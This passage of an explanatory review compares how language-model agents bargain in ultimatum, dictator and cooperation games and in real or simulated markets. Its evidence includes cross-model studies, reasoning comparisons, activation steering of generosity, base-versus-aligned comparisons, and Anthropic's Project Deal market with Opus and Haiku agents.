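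These averages cover only completed deals, but 22% of the Qwen negotiations failed when the seller had the information, compared with 13% when neither side did. If each failure counts as zero, the buyer's average barely changes, at 0.56 instead of 0.57, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. In the DeepSeek games, failures were about equally common in both conditions, so the buyer's gain there is more reliable.

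The sellers had understood the information, since their written reasoning identified the buyer's priorities far more accurately than that of uninformed sellers. To see what went wrong next, Cosentino and colleagues examined every turn on which a player moved towards something it thought the other side wanted. On average, these offers did not also improve the terms that mattered most to the player making them. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way. Across 123 sedan sales, the opening price predicted the final price much better than the weight either side put on price.

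A stricter prompt didn't help. It required each player, before every offer, to name something to give up and something to ask for in return. When both sides had information, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one game, the buyer offered a larger down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller countered with accessories in exchange for a $5,000 allowance. Each offer was a sensible trade, but together they brought the two sides no closer to agreement.

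Qian and colleagues found the same readiness to concede in their chip game. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Groups of three GPT-4o players still achieved 62% of the possible gains in the version with three types of chip, slightly more than the 59% achieved by groups of people. When every player in a group is too generous, each also benefits from the others' generosity, so a generous player loses out only against a tougher opponent.

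The car sales show that two capable models from 2025 had trouble using the information they had. They don't show that weaker models are worse at this, because both sides in each sale were the same model. Some models may have less trouble. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning explicitly accounted for how quickly each side lost money by waiting, while Qwen3-Max, also a flagship, mostly made passive counteroffers slightly above cost when it was selling.

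### Profit that disappears and profit that changes hands

Misread rules, failed deals and loss-making deals become much rarer as models improve, and the flagships in the supply negotiations had no failed or loss-making deals when they played against copies of themselves. Anchoring, slow agreement and concessions with nothing in return do not show this trend. The remaining mistakes therefore mostly affect how the money is split or how long agreement takes, and seldom whether there is a deal.

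GPT-5 mini, for example, closed every deal but still earned less than GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu's profit figures for GPT-5.2 bargaining against itself can be compared with those for GPT-5.2 bargaining against GPT-5 mini.

| Change | Profit lost by the side that changes models | Gained by the other side | Lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini replaces GPT-5.2 as buyer | $45 | $5 | $40 |
| GPT-5 mini replaces GPT-5.2 as seller | $247 | $217 | $29 |

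As a buyer, GPT-5 mini loses little, and most of the loss benefits nobody. The amounts in that row are small enough that they could be due to chance. As a seller, it costs its user over five times as much, but this barely lowers efficiency because nearly all of the money goes to the buyer. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4.1 mini's low payoff against Gemini 2.5 Pro also came mainly from getting small shares rather than from failed games.

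The distinction also affects what a user can do about the problem. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, records failed deals separately from prices worse than the agent's own limit, and a program can check for such prices. A profit check would have stopped the buyer from paying $2,400 for goods worth $2,161, but it would not have stopped a responder from accepting $17 out of $100, because $17 is still a gain.

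## What changes between generations: size, reasoning, training and prompts

GPT-5 mini earned less than GPT-5.2 in the supply negotiations, but the two models differ in size, release date and probably training, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Most pairs of releases raise the same problem, because developers may change the number of parameters, the training text, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, and how long it reasons before answering. To find out which change affects a model's offers, a researcher has to vary one and keep the others fixed.

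| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Tier | Generation, training method, prompt |
| Generation | Release | Tier, reasoning setting, prompt |
| Reasoning | Reasoning on or off | The model, the prompt |
| Assistant training | The model before and after it | Size, original training text, prompt |
| Prompt | Instructions or wording | The model and its settings |

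Anyone can vary the prompt, and many models let users switch reasoning on and off. The effects of size and generation are harder to isolate because developers seldom publish everything they changed. To compare a model before and after assistant training, researchers need both versions. Developers of open-weight models often release both, but commercial developers rarely do.

### Cooperation and bargaining in 25 models

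*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Most of the games, apparently including the ultimatum game, lasted ten rounds, and each prompt listed all the earlier moves. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies. The other nine, which were larger, played only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

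The models played competitive and coordination games in similar ways. The coefficient of variation across models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which reflects how well a model anticipates other players' reasoning.

Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The coefficient of variation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.5. The rates are averages over ten games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

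There is less evidence on bargaining. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum in the ultimatum game, close to the human average. Affonso writes that OpenAI's newest models offered less, but gives no figure.

In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the demands add up to 100% or less, and otherwise both get nothing. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. Modest demands can waste money, since two players who each ask for 32% leave 36% of the sum unclaimed. This can't happen in the ultimatum game when the responder accepts.

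Affonso concludes that cooperation does not predict how much a model demands. In cross-play, average demands ranged only from 32% to 51%, whatever the model's cooperation rate. The paper gives the example of a model that cooperates 70% of the time and demands no less than others, but only the four larger Claude models cooperate that often, and none of them took part in cross-play. The most cooperative model that did was Gemini 3 Flash, at 56.8%. Comparing developers suggests the opposite of Affonso's conclusion, since Anthropic's models cooperate the most and demand less than OpenAI's newest ones.

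The sixteen models in cross-play differ by 55 percentage points in their cooperation rates but by at most 19 in their demands. The range in cooperation therefore still seems a poor guide to how widely their ultimatum offers vary.

### Generation, tier and opponents

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's releases and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. But the OpenAI series begins with a "mini" model and ends with a "nano" model, a smaller tier, and the pattern is different when the models are sorted by tier.

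| Tier | Cooperation rates in order of release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI mini | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5%, GPT-5 mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI nano | GPT-4.1 nano 15.1%, GPT-5 nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

Cooperation declined among OpenAI's small models even within a single tier, falling by 44 percentage points in the mini tier and by about 14 in the nano tier. Tier also matters, since GPT-4.1 nano cooperated 23 points less than GPT-4.1 mini, which came out at the same time. The full-size models show no steady trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3 and almost as often as GPT-4.1.

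Google's Flash models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a tier and faced the same kinds of opponents. Their cooperation rose steadily and by a large amount. In the Pro tier, however, cooperation fell by about 20 points with the next release, so the rise doesn't hold for Google's models in general.

Mixing tiers also leads Affonso to warn, mistakenly, that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. GPT-5 mini cooperates one-eighth as often as GPT-4o mini and defects almost twice as often (94% of the time, up from about 50%).

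Another weakness of comparing tiers is that the larger models faced different opponents from the smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheaper model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 71.5% of the time. After an opponent cooperated, Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time and Opus 92.8%. After a defection, both cooperated about 5% of the time. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 50% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus's opponents.

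If Haiku had faced the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus, it would have cooperated in about 51% of these rounds instead of 37%. So up to 14 points of the gap between the two could come from the opponents. The true share is probably smaller, because some opponents retaliate, and a less cooperative model therefore causes some of the defections it faces.

When an opponent had just cooperated, GPT-5 mini cooperated 10.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 64.8%. The gap could come from size, training or GPT-5.4's later release, but not from differences between their opponents.

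Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation. But cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so knowing only that a model comes from one of these developers helps little in predicting its rate. The developer is more informative for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%.

### What reasoning does to giving and refusing

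Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which could explain some of the differences between generations. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models with and without this ability, running each game 100 times.

| Without and with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma |
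|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% and 42.0% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% and 29.7% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% and 27.6% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0% and 32.1% | 100% and 96% |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair. Li and Shirado compare this to a theory that people are generous on impulse and greedier when they stop to think.

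Reasoning had a mixed effect on ultimatum responders. The average acceptance threshold fell from 10.0% to 6.8% for OpenAI's pair and from 9.2% to 7.6% for Google's, but these differences are small enough to be chance. It rose from 10.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek's pair and also rose for Claude. If reasoning simply made models more self-interested, all four thresholds should have fallen.

Three of the four pairs also consist of separately released models, so o1 may differ from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, its giving fell by about nine percentage points, but its cooperation barely changed. Affonso found similarly small effects on cooperation, which fell from 39.8% to 39.3% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash when reasoning was switched on. The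 large drops in the other pairs may therefore be due in large part to differences in training.

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. In a public goods game, where contributions to a shared pool benefit everyone but cost the contributor, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it reasoned in fifteen steps. This comparison keeps the model fixed, but the steps may have added a goal as well as more reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest".

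The prompt can matter more than reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's experiment, but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's ten cooperation games. Affonso's games are repeated and differ in length, wording and opponents, and some are not prisoner's dilemmas. Still, this model's gap of nearly 90 points is larger than any change between generations in the table above. Google's apparent rise starts from that 8.3%, and it would have started near the top with the other prompt.

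Li and Shirado did not test ultimatum proposers, and the effect of reasoning on offers isn't obvious from the dictator game. Less generosity would lower an offer, but a model that reasons further ahead might raise it to avoid rejection. In the tests by Polachek and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gave nothing in the dictator game and offered 4% in the ultimatum game, so it took some account of the responder's power to reject. A responder with the threshold that Li and Shirado measured for R1 would have rejected that offer.

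Reasoning can also raise a model's own earnings while reducing the group's total. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds of a public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But groups of only o1 averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o. In the ultimatum game, selfish play reduces the total only when it leads to a rejection, so these losses wouldn't carry over directly.

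### Telling a model to be greedy

A generous default matters less if users can override it by telling the model to bargain selfishly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless.

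The players had up to five rounds to divide $10. The proposer made every offer, including those that followed a rejection. Backward induction therefore gives the proposer nearly everything, as in the one-shot game.

The models mostly followed their instructions at the start. Proposers told to be greedy described their opening strategy as greedy in 896 of 899 games, and those told to be fair described theirs as fair in 848 of 900. Selfless proposers chose a generous strategy in 740 of 899. But greedy proposers ended up with 60% to 64% of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy person to keep at least 70%, and suggest that training for cooperation makes the models play less greedily.

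This comparison overstates the shortfall. The 70% standard applies to opening proposals, while the 60% to 64% is what remained after bargaining, and a proposer who opens greedily often has to concede when the responder keeps refusing. The greedy openings do show some restraint. On average, they missed the greedy range by about six percentage points of the sum more than fair openings missed an equal split.

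A correction in October 2026 removed another piece of evidence, the finding that greedy proposers came closer to human behavior when they departed from their greedy strategy. That finding came partly from comparisons with strategies that no greedy player had chosen. After the correction, greedy players came closer to the expected behavior when they used greedy strategies.

Yadav and colleagues then ran a smaller test, with ten games per condition, on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that Opus 4.8, though told to be greedy, proposed equal splits to fair and greedy responders, but the detailed results show that it didn't open with equal splits. All its opening offers met the 70% standard. Without added reasoning instructions, its rejected offers averaged 25% of the sum. It moved to an equal split in the fifth and last round, when another rejection would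 have left it with nothing.

Opus 4.8 kept 89% to 90% in the first round against selfless responders, so its equal splits look more like a concession to a responder who would not take less than a failure to be greedy. GPT-5.2 also opened within the greedy range, but kept only 47% to 48% on average against greedy responders.

When Opus 4.8 was instructed to be selfless, with no added reasoning instructions, it gave everything to fair responders, who took an average of 4.6 rounds to accept. With GPT-5.4 nano, selfless proposers and greedy responders reached a deal in only three of ten games, and in all three the proposer got the full $10 and the responder got nothing. Almost every offer the greedy responders rejected would have given them at least 60%. The model most likely misread which share belonged to which player. Both players were copies of the same low-tier model, so either or both could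 have made the mistake.

The reasoning instructions had less reliable effects than the personalities. In the main experiment, some prompts told the model to think about its own beliefs and intentions or the other player's. Yadav and colleagues initially found that these prompts brought several decisions closer to human ones, but seven of the eight effects were no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the similarity between the ten repetitions of each condition. The effects of the greedy and selfless instructions on proposers were much more robust to this adjustment.

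Wang and colleagues similarly found that assigning a persona changed 36% of four models' decisions in the games but made no significant difference to any model's consistency in a separate test. That test measured whether a model's choices were consistent enough to reflect a single goal. Changes in format, such as putting all the questions in one prompt, made choices much less consistent for the small Llama and Qwen models but hardly affected GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. Larger models may therefore reason more dependably without being more stable in how they share.

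### Changing generosity inside one model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal activity directly rather than through prompts. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model already trained as an assistant.

In the dictator game, the model gave away 46.4% on average under neutral instructions. Calling the model "generous" in the prompt raised the average only to 49.1%, while calling it "selfish" lowered the average to 22.1%.

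Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of this difference with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features. For each feature, they measured how closely it lined up with the difference in the model's activity between the generous and selfish prompts. They kept only features that pointed the same way across nine pairs of prompts, which varied the amounts and wording, and selected the strongest 2,048, about 0.024% of all the features.

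To test whether the features cause generosity or merely accompany it, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values from the selfish prompt. They grouped some of the features by whether they were more active in quick judgments or in multi-step reasoning tasks. Replacing the reasoning-related group reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the two prompts. Replacing the quick-judgment group reduced it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features reduced it by 0.6 points.

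They then combined the two groups into a single direction, f, and added it to the model's internal state, h, under a neutral prompt:

new state = h + α · f

A positive α moves the model towards the generous pattern and a negative one towards the selfish pattern. Gifts in the dictator game moved towards an equal split when α was positive and towards zero when it was negative.

The same direction also worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor can send money to a partner who may return some of it, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. The model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, used as a control, hardly changed, so the intervention doesn't simply push every number up or down.

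In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised both the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept. The second effect is surprising if the steering direction represents altruism, because a more altruistic responder should accept less. A preference for equal shares would explain both changes, as well as the movement towards half in the dictator game. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, steering seems to increase the model's dislike of being ahead as well as its dislike of being behind.

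This finding may help explain how default behavior could change between generations. If one internal direction influences offers, thresholds and investments, training that changes that direction for one kind of task could also change behavior in the others. But Zhang and colleagues studied only one small model. They studied it only after assistant training, so their results don't show whether that training created the direction, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

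### Does training for helpfulness make models too generous?

A language model that has only been trained to predict text is called a base model. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies to make it helpful, polite and safe. This second stage is often called alignment.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback makes models give too much. Yadav and colleagues use it to explain why greedy players settle for less than expected, and Affonso uses it to explain why models from different developers cooperate to different degrees. The explanation is plausible, since human raters probably prefer answers that sound fair. But all three infer it from the behavior of models that have already had this training. Affonso and Yadav's team both acknowledge that their experiments can't identify the cause.

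Training for helpfulness doesn't make every model generous. GPT-5 mini is also an assistant, yet it offered an average of only 7.5% in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment. Cooperation more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, although both are assistants. The effect must at least depend on how the training is done or on other factors.

The explanation also doesn't specify whom the model is helping. An assistant advising a proposer should presumably help its user keep more of the money, and four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered less when they advised a person. The same kind of training might make a model offer more when it plays for itself than when it plays for someone else.

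The human-feedback explanation also makes only loose predictions about the size of offers. Araujo and Uhlig use it to explain offers far above what people make, while Gu uses it to explain offers close to the human average. Both could be right about different models. But if the explanation fits offers of both 80% and 40%, researchers need to use it to predict, before the experiment, which one a given kind of training will produce.

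The original training text could also explain equal offers. People often write about equal splits, and research on the ultimatum game reports them as the usual offer. A base model could learn from this text to offer half before anyone trains it to be helpful. A difference between two assistants would then come at least partly from differences in that text.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) comes closer to a test because it compares base models with their aligned versions. It measures how well the models in 120 such pairs predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in repeated games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with delay, and the models had to predict whether the person would accept.

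The base model predicted better than the aligned model in 75 of the 79 usable bargaining comparisons, and in 213 of 235 across all the games. The prompt format did not cause the gap. When both versions got identical plain text, the base models still predicted better five times as often as the aligned ones, and the ratio was about the same when both got the aligned model's chat format.

The pattern reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models predicted people better in one-shot games with two choices per player and in the first round of the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave. Such predictions work well enough in simple games, but less well once people start reacting to what has happened.

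These results are about predictions, not offers, but they suggest another way training could affect payoffs. A proposer needs to judge which offers the responder will refuse. If alignment makes that judgment worse after the first round, a model could offer the wrong amount without being any more generous. The results don't show whether it would offer too much or too little, because Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation. This measures whether a model gives higher chances of acceptance to the offers people accept, not whether those chances are too high or too low overall.

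### A comparison before and after training

A direct test would take one base model and its aligned version and have both make offers in the ultimatum and dictator games. Size and original training text would be the same, so any difference would come from the later training. If U is the average ultimatum offer and D the average dictator gift, then:

change in generosity = D after − D before

change in caution = (U − D) after − (U − D) before

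Suppose the base model gives 30% in the dictator game and offers 40% in the ultimatum game, while the aligned version gives 50% in both. Generosity, measured by the dictator game, has risen by 20 points. Caution, the extra amount offered in the ultimatum game, has fallen from 10 points to zero. The ultimatum offer has therefore risen by only 10 points, so using it alone would understate the increase in generosity by half.

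A base model continues text instead of answering questions, so getting an offer from it takes some care. Researchers could give both versions the same sentence to complete and read off the probability of each possible amount, much as Zhang and colleagues did for gifts in the dictator game. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts in ordinary language, their base models put too little probability on valid answers to be usable, so the team had to use a more structured format. They also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid answers.

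The base model and the assistant may also be doing different tasks. A base model that completes "I offer" may be predicting what a typical person would write, while the assistant may be giving its own offer. If the average offer rises from 40% to 50%, the cause could be this difference in whose offer is given rather than a change in preference. Adding a prompt in which a named person makes the offer would help, because both models would then be predicting someone else's choice.

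Assistant training teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and answer in a certain style, as well as to be helpful, so even a clear difference from the base model would not show that helpfulness was the cause. Researchers could train three copies of the same base model: one on ordinary instructions, one with ratings for helpfulness and one with ratings for politeness. If helpfulness is the cause, the copy trained for helpfulness should give more than the one trained on ordinary instructions. If all three give more than the base model by the same amount, learning to follow instructions is the likelier cause.

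The copies should play for themselves and also advise a user, with several wordings of each prompt. When they advise a proposer, the second copy should recommend lower offers than the first if helpfulness means serving the user, and higher offers if it means being kind to everyone. Zhang and colleagues' steering method could then show whether the direction that raises offers in the aligned model also raises them in the base model. If it does, pretraining probably taught the model to prefer equal shares, and assistant training only changed how strongly the model acts on that preference.

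## Whether the payoff gap appears when agents trade for real users

The models in the experiments so far bargained over imaginary money or goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic ran the market in December 2025 and, in part of the experiment, secretly gave some employees a weaker model.

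### One market, run four times

Each employee had $100 to spend. They talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and couldn't ask their owners for approval.

Anthropic ran this market four times with the same people. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Both models belong to the same family and generation, so Runs B and C mainly compare tiers.

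The employees exchanged goods only for the 186 deals in Run A, worth just over $4,000 in total. They learned which run counted only after they had answered a survey. Every agent in Run A was Opus, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. The gap in the mixed runs is what Haiku users would have lost if one of those runs had counted.

### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed runs, Opus users closed 2.07 more deals than Haiku users. Anthropic estimated this with person fixed effects, which means giving each person a separate baseline:

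deals = person's baseline + β × Opus + random variation

Opus is 1 if the person's agent used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku, and β is the effect of the stronger model. The baseline accounts for differences between people that don't depend on the model, such as having twenty desirable items to sell rather than one broken lamp. Suppose a person made seven deals with Opus in Run B and five with Haiku in Run C. Their baseline is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and leaves a difference of two deals. People who had the same model in both runs provide no such comparison, so the estimate depends on those who switched. With random assignment, that would be about half of the 69 people.

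A gap of two deals is large, since the average person made only 5.7 deals per run (782 deals over four runs, with two people in each deal). Part of the gap may be trade that Opus agents took from Haiku agents, because they were competing for the same goods, and an Opus agent that buys a bicycle prevents a Haiku agent from buying it. Haiku's presence probably didn't reduce trade much overall. Run A had 186 deals and the other three runs averaged 199, so the mixed runs can have averaged fewer than Run A only if Run D had more than 224.

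Anthropic compared the prices that the same item sold for in different runs. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The published p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so both effects are probably real but could be small. In a simpler comparison of the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more.

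The seller's $2.68 is 13% of the mean price of $20.05 and 22% of the median price of $12. The mean is the fairer comparison because expensive items have a large influence on an average measured in dollars.

Opening prices seem to explain some of the gap, as they did in the simulated sales. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. An Opus agent suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. Haiku, representing the same seller, sold a folding bike to the same buyer for $38.

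Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated buyer effect, but it compares different items, so it isn't good evidence that Opus was especially good at exploiting Haiku. The estimates for identical items cover only completed deals. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate how well they bargained. Opus agents were about seven percentage points more likely to sell a given item, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

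The sample limits how far these numbers generalise. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and using money the company gave them. The two mixed runs used the same people and interviews, so they are closer to one market repeated than to two independent markets. Anthropic, which sells both models, calls the experiment a pilot.

### Whether the users noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with the deals was 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.378).

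Participants also ranked their results from the four runs, without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. By a standard test, the result would be statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred the same model. Even if 70% of all such users preferred their Opus results, a sample of this size would reach 20 only about half the time. The survey supports Anthropic's statement that Haiku users didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but it is too small to show that people can't tell the difference.

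People in a real trade might not notice that the gains are split unequally. Suppose a seller would accept $30 for a bike and a buyer would pay up to $80, so the trade creates a gain of $50. At a price of $65, the seller gets $35 of that gain and the buyer gets $15, or 30%. A responder who receives 30% in the ultimatum game can see how unequal the split is, but the buyer of the bike knows only that it cost $15 less than they were willing to pay, and may be quite pleased with the deal.

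Getting the right item may also matter more to people than a few dollars. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake that wouldn't show up in a price comparison.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, and AI agents traded on their behalf for books they would enjoy. After a five-minute chat with its user, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the user's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their users.

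### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants in the first market asked their agents to be tough, and others asked them to be nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the remaining difference wasn't significant, and neither was the effect on the chance of a sale. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, but that difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.778).

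These results don't rule out an effect of instructions. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a 95% interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random. *Project Swap* is a stronger test, because Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

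Asking an agent to be aggressive may be a mistake. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and had the agents negotiate more than 180,000 times. MIT Sloan reports that ruthless agents did not do best, though many entrants had expected them to. This fits the ultimatum game result for the cunning version of GPT-4, where failed deals offset its wins.

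### Bargaining over products with a known retail price

Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of models in *The Automated but Risky Game*, though without real users. Nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, played buyer and seller in every combination. They bargained for up to 30 rounds over 50 real products, drawn from a set of electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The main measure was the discount:

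discount = (retail price − final price) / retail price

The average discount depended much more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. It varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, and by 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

The pattern is similar with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, which suggests that it is not limited to GPT-3.5, the weakest. The table covers 39 negotiations in which every pairing reached a deal.

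| Other model | Discount when R1 sells to it | Discount when R1 buys from it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |

The retail price probably explains part of this asymmetry. When R1 plays itself, the buyer pays 93.9% of the retail price, so a buyer who didn't bargain at all would pay only about 6.5% more. A weak seller's price can fall much further before it reaches the seller's cost. In Anthropic's market, where second-hand goods had no common retail price, the seller and buyer effects were almost equal. But the retail price can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini also lost much more as a seller than as a buyer in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations.

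In dollars, the weak buyers paid up to about 2% more than R1 did, and the weak sellers took in 9.5% less on average. The second figure is lost revenue, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The percentage loss in profit must be larger. Suppose a product retails at $100 and costs the seller $70. At the discounts in the table, R1 would sell it to another R1 for $93.90 and make $23.90, while GPT-3.5 would sell it to R1 for $82.60 and make $12.60. GPT-3.5's price would be 12% lower than R1's, and its profit would be 47% lower.

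Among six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones also got better deals, both against the other Qwen models and against R1. This doesn't seem to be a general rule. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found a similar trend among Gemini models but no consistent link between size and performance across all the models it tested.

Good prices didn't guarantee high earnings. The o3 model got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 balanced price and sales better, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. Some missed deals weren't mistakes, because two of the five budget levels left no room for a profitable sale.

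Weaker models were also more likely to break their users' limits. Qwen 2.5 7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user's budget was $500.

### Newer models and deployed agents

More recent simulations still find differences between leading models. On the negotiation benchmark in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 42.3 points. GPT-5.4 scored 35.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 34.8, while no open-weight model scored above 25.1. Models ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations, so the low scores mostly reflect agreements that missed possible gains. *PieArena* (2026) had models negotiate business-school cases and collected 167 sessions between people at an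 elite business school. It found that the best models performed at the level of MBA students.

Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a test of five leading models to see which does better when two agents bargain, and why. Yale's announcement does not name the models or the winner.

Tests of shopping agents suggest that users may lose more from other failures than from poor bargaining. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping trips by nine models, which bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of the trips, though Claude Opus never did. In a test by the payments company Visa, agents failed nearly half the time at tasks such as buying a television (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). A buyer who falls for a fake deal could lose the whole price, while having Haiku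 as an agent cost a buyer $2.45 per item.

Companies have also started using such agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study in which shopping assistants working for sellers in live online stores raised sales and reduced returns. Fewer returns suggest that customers found more suitable products, but neither result shows how buyers and sellers divided the gains.

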